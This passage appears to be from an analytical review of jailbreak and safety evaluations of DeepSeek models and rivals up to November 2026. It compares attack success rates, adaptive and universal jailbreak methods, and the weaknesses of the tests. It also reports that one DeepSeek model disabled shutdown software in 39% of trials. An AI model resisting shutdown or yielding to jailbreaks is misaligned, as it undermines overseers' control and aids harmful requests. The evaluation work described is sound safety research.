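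On direct requests, R1 usually did worse than V3. The difference in Marjanović and colleagues' study is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent). It was largest for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where V3 gave harmful answers to 4% of requests and R1 to 46%. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 did better than V3 on AIR-Bench but worse in their cyberattack and coding tests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, R1 was worse than V3 at picking out risky content in multiple-choice questions (71% correct against 84%) but refused more of the risky requests (68% against 60%).

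The studies split evenly on jailbreaks. Ying and colleagues suggest that R1 is at greater risk because users can see its reasoning, but V3, which shows no reasoning, usually did worse in their jailbreak test.

Even a consistent gap would not prove that reasoning training weakens a model's safeguards. DeepSeek trained R1 from the untuned base model rather than from V3, and that training included its own safety stage. The two models therefore differ in their safety training as well as in their reasoning.

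*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) used 35 sets of attack prompts to compare three reasoning models, including the full R1, with non-reasoning models from the same families. The attacks succeeded slightly less often against the reasoning models (42.5%) than against the others (45.5%). The rates were 34.9% for R1 and 39.1% for V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

This average is weaker evidence against Cisco's suggestion than it appears, because it combines very different tests. Four of the 35 sets test whether a model will produce web code that could run in someone's browser, which has little to do with refusing to help with crimes. The reasoning models did far better on those four sets. If we exclude them and weight the other 31 sets equally, both groups average about 49%.

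TAP, the attack most like Cisco's, gave a very different result, succeeding 81.5% of the time against R1 and 3.7% against V3. Cisco's researchers had used this branching search as a comparison, and three of them had helped invent it. The TAP scores probably rest on very few prompts, since they are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 answers per model. But a difference of 22 successes to one is unlikely to be luck. TAP succeeded less often against a reasoning model that NVIDIA built from Llama (25.9%) than against ordinary Llama (48.1%), so training in reasoning doesn't always create this weakness.

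Zhou and colleagues examined R1's written reasoning to see how its refusals fail. R1 usually refuses when its reasoning addresses safety and concludes that the request is unsafe. Under jailbreaks, the reasoning sometimes didn't mention safety at all. In other cases, it identified the danger but R1 complied anyway, or it accepted the attacker's cover story. A model can use reasoning to catch harmful requests, but it has to learn to do so.

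The same study includes something closer to a before-and-after test. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter distilled model by training Llama 3.3 on R1's output. The distilled model was less safe than the original Llama on direct requests. On AIR-Bench, for example, safe responses fell from 53% to 46%. But jailbreaks worked less often on the distilled model, 75% of the time against 82% for the original. Zhou and colleagues point to earlier research in which further training weakened safeguards even when nobody intended it, so the reasoning in R1's output may not be the cause of the drop in safety. In any case, DeepSeek did not make the full R1 this way.

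A simpler explanation is that R1 did not get enough safety training. Marjanović and colleagues call its weakness "unsurprising" for this reason, and Zhou and colleagues offer the same hypothesis. DeepSeek's account of the training partly supports them. The company labelled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, compared with the 66,000 pairs of answers it used to teach helpfulness, and trained a model on these labels to score R1's answers for safety. But it used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. DeepSeek limited their use because a model trained for longer on such scores may learn to exploit the scoring instead of improving.

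OpenAI's models are further evidence that reasoning does not have to make a model unsafe. OpenAI trained o1 to reason about written safety rules before answering, a method that Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring for R1. In their tests, o3-mini resisted both direct requests and jailbreaks better than R1, though they note that OpenAI's full set of safeguards is not public.

Too little safety training, or the wrong kind, therefore fits the evidence better than low cost or reasoning itself. Low cost alone cannot explain why R1 usually does worse than V3 on direct requests, because the two share an inexpensive base model. Cisco could still be right in a looser sense if DeepSeek saved money by doing less safety work. Ying and colleagues suggest something similar about V3, but they offer no evidence of what DeepSeek spent or left out.

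A proper test would compare versions of R1 from before and after each stage of training. DeepSeek had such versions, and its paper compares five of them on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but not on safety.

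## Tests of newer DeepSeek models and their rivals, to November 2026

The gap in Cisco's January 2025 scores lasted into 2026, in that DeepSeek's models were still easy to jailbreak and the best-protected American models were not. It is much harder to tell whether the gap widened or narrowed, because the later tests, including Cisco's own, measured success differently.

### Open models in late 2025

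In November 2025, Cisco published tests of eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1, an update of the company's V3 chat model. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) describe two separate tests. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 attack prompts, drawn at random from Cisco's private collection, with no follow-up. In the multi-turn test, an attacker model held conversations that averaged five to ten turns and adapted its messages to the target's answers. Neither test used the January team's method of rewording each request until it worked.

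| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4 | 6.3% | 54.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.3% | 39.7% |

V3.1 did second worst in single messages and fourth worst in conversations. Cisco gives no confidence intervals, but with 1,024 prompts the sampling error on V3.1's single-turn rate is only about 2.4 percentage points either way. Even so, V3.1, Llama and Gemma are too close to rank on single messages. In conversations, the attacks worked three times as often on V3.1 as on Gemma. (Gemma 3 1B is a tiny model, and part of its good score may come from being unable to do what the attacker wanted.)

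The multi-turn rates are less certain because Cisco reports 499 conversations "across all models", which could mean 499 for each model or 499 in total, about 62 each. V3.1 scored better than Llama and Qwen, a difference that is probably real if each model had 499 conversations but could easily be chance if each had about 62.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's side of the conversations and judged whether the attacks had succeeded. Cisco describes no human check like the one in January, and warns that the results may include false positives and negatives. It also counted more things as failures, such as a model revealing its hidden instructions. Cisco ran the study itself, using its own commercial testing product.

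Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, surveyed models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, in the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it used a test with 31 jailbreak methods, and only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Google's models did not. Concordia also found that open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, except on biological risks.

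### Closed models in May 2026

Cisco next tested 15 closed models, whose parameters the public cannot download. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, so DeepSeek was not among them. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the work as a follow-up to the November study, and it again scored single-turn and multi-turn attacks separately. This time Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts, made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, and stated approximate 95% intervals. For an attack success rate p measured on n attempts, the margin on either side is

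1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a rate of 50%, this gives about 14 points for 50 tasks and 2.2 points for 2,006 prompts.

The multi-turn margins of error are probably too narrow. The formula treats every attack as independent, but Cisco made nearly five attacks per conversation, and those are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all attacks in a conversation had the same result, the margin at a 50% success rate would be about 10 points, given about 97 conversations per model, instead of the formula's 4.5.

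The single-turn rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% and the multi-turn rates from 7.9% to 88.3%. These differences are far too large for sampling error to explain, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. Single-turn attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 34% of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 7.9% of the time against Nova 2 Lite, the lowest rate among the 15 models.

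January's single-message ranking might also have changed in conversations. Some rankings do stay the same. The five Claude models stayed below 4% in single messages and below 17% in conversations, clearly beating Gemini 3 Pro on both. But a buyer could not have known from the single-message scores alone which rankings would hold.

The report also adds evidence against blaming R1's weakness on reasoning itself, though only from one model made by another company. Cisco tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on, and the single-turn rate also fell.

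Cisco paid for this study too. Some of its prompts were chosen because they were known to work well, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. The report takes the success labels from Cisco's existing data and does not explain how they were assigned.

### DeepSeek V4 in spring and summer 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, its flagship open-weight model, in April 2026. FAR.AI, the research group that had tested R1 the year before, published its results for V4 Pro in May in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The researchers asked the model for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused every direct request, but with jailbreaks it complied 98% to 100% of the time in each area.

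V4 Pro would have earned a perfect score on a test that used only direct requests. The team used three jailbreaks, one of which had already circulated on social media as a jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2, and worked on V4 Pro unchanged. The attackers in January had searched for a working message for each task, but each of these jailbreaks worked on nearly every request. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept almost all of its skill in biology, chemistry and coding, so it could give detailed answers.

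The team sent its messages through DeepSeek's official API, which other programs use to reach the hosted model. If DeepSeek ran a filter there, it did not stop the attacks. In DeepSeek's own tests of R1, the company's filter had cut the share of unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4.3%. The API may lack that filter, or these jailbreaks may have got past it more often.

FAR.AI does not say in its post who judged the answers, who paid for the work or how many requests it used. Two of the jailbreaks succeeded 99.6% of the time, which suggests at least about 200 requests for each.

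In July, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared V4 with American models in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report mainly about another Chinese model. CAISI used 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, and had other models grade the answers. It judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than V4 and Kimi K2.6, the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than those two, but far more than the American models did.

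V4 did worse than the American models on the same biology questions, which is the most direct evidence that a gap remained in mid-2026. However, CAISI ran the American models with filters and the Chinese models without them, so training may not explain the whole gap.

Cloud company Ubicloud published another comparison that month, commissioned from a firm called Superagent. Three of the four models refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench prompts, and V4 Pro appears to have been the exception. When attacks adapted to the target, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted them better than V4 Pro and the two other open models did. Ubicloud is a vendor, so its study deserves some caution, but the result agrees with CAISI's.

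FAR.AI then tested four closed models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

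DeepSeek was not among the four. But assuming similar requests, all three jailbreaks from the May test would easily meet the three-quarters threshold. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would need 15 minutes to two and a half hours for each. V4 Pro therefore looks much closer to Grok and Gemini than to Claude and GPT. As in the 2025 survey, the weaker group included American models.

### Two Chinese assessments in autumn 2026

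In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with origins at Tsinghua University, released tests of a newer and smaller model, V4.1 Flash-1017. A Reuters story on AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), says that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests. But when warned that shutdown was coming, it still disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

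These 34 evaluations tested whether the model would exceed its instructions or evade oversight when acting as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. They did not test whether an attacker could get it to help with a crime, so the 39% is not an attack success rate. Fangcun used the public API and took no money from DeepSeek. It warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. AsiaOne does not report how Fangcun judged the outcomes.

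In November, Concordia AI published an assessment that included jailbreak tests of V4 Pro 0813, the version DeepSeek had released on 13 August. Seven of the 36 evaluations measured resistance to attacks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The others covered dangerous abilities and the model's own tendencies.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). According to the report, Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The report also states that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that DeepSeek had agreed beforehand not to change or block anything.

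These are good terms, though a company that picks its own evaluator could pick a more lenient one next time. The findings show little sign of favouritism. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. External filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. Concordia AI also found the August version substantially safer than the April one. With filters, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test.

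Concordia's summary leaves out the starting scores, so a drop of 40 to 65 points is hard to interpret. A model that falls from 95 to 55 still resists a fair amount, while one that falls from 45 to 5 resists almost nothing. The summary also doesn't name the judge.

### Why the percentages cannot measure progress

These tests can't establish that DeepSeek's models became much more resistant to jailbreaks and then lost that resistance. R1 scored 100% in January 2025, V3.1 scored 18% that November, and V4 Pro later scored 98% to 100% in FAR.AI's testing.

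| Test | DeepSeek model | Attack | Judge | Who paid | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Nov 2025 | V3.1 | Single prompts; adaptive conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo for conversations | Cisco | 18% single-turn, 80% multi-turn |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | V4 Pro (April) | Three fixed jailbreaks | Not named | Not stated | 98–100% in every area |
| CAISI, July 2026 | V4 | Best of 30 public jailbreaks (cyber requests) | Other models | US government | Apparently less resistant than GLM-5.2 |
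| Fangcun AI, Oct 2026 | V4.1 Flash-1017 | None (agent behaviour) | Not reported | Not DeepSeek | Disabled shutdown software in 39% of trials |
| Concordia AI, Nov 2026 | V4 Pro 0813 | Adaptive jailbreaks | Not named in summary | DeepSeek | Safety scores down 40–65 points |

The biggest obstacle is that the figures measure different things. January's 100% probably allowed up to 240 tries per task, while the 18% for V3.1 is the share of single prompts that worked. Suppose that every try at a task had an independent 18% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 16 tries, a single batch in the January team's search, would be

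1 − 0.82^16 ≈ 96%

and in 240 tries it would be practically 100%. Real tries are not independent, since some requests are harder than others and rewordings of one request resemble each other. But the same model could plausibly score 18% on one measure and close to 100% on the other. The same arithmetic turns GPT-5.4's 2.7% into more than 99% after 240 tries, so a low score on single prompts says little about how a model would fare against a persistent search.

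The tests also used different requests. HarmBench's standard tasks include misinformation and harassment, while FAR.AI asked only about mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Developers have the most reason to train models to refuse the most serious requests, so V4 Pro's refusal of every direct request can't be compared with R1's harmful answers to 30% of HarmBench requests. The filters varied too. CAISI tested V4 without any, while tests through DeepSeek's API included whatever filters the company runs there.

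Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Concordia found that V4 Pro became safer between April and August 2026, and Fangcun found V4.1 Flash safer in several respects than earlier V4 models. Both are reasonable evidence that DeepSeek has made recent progress, but neither comparison includes R1. R1's weights are still public, so anyone could test it and V4 Pro with the same requests, attack and judge.
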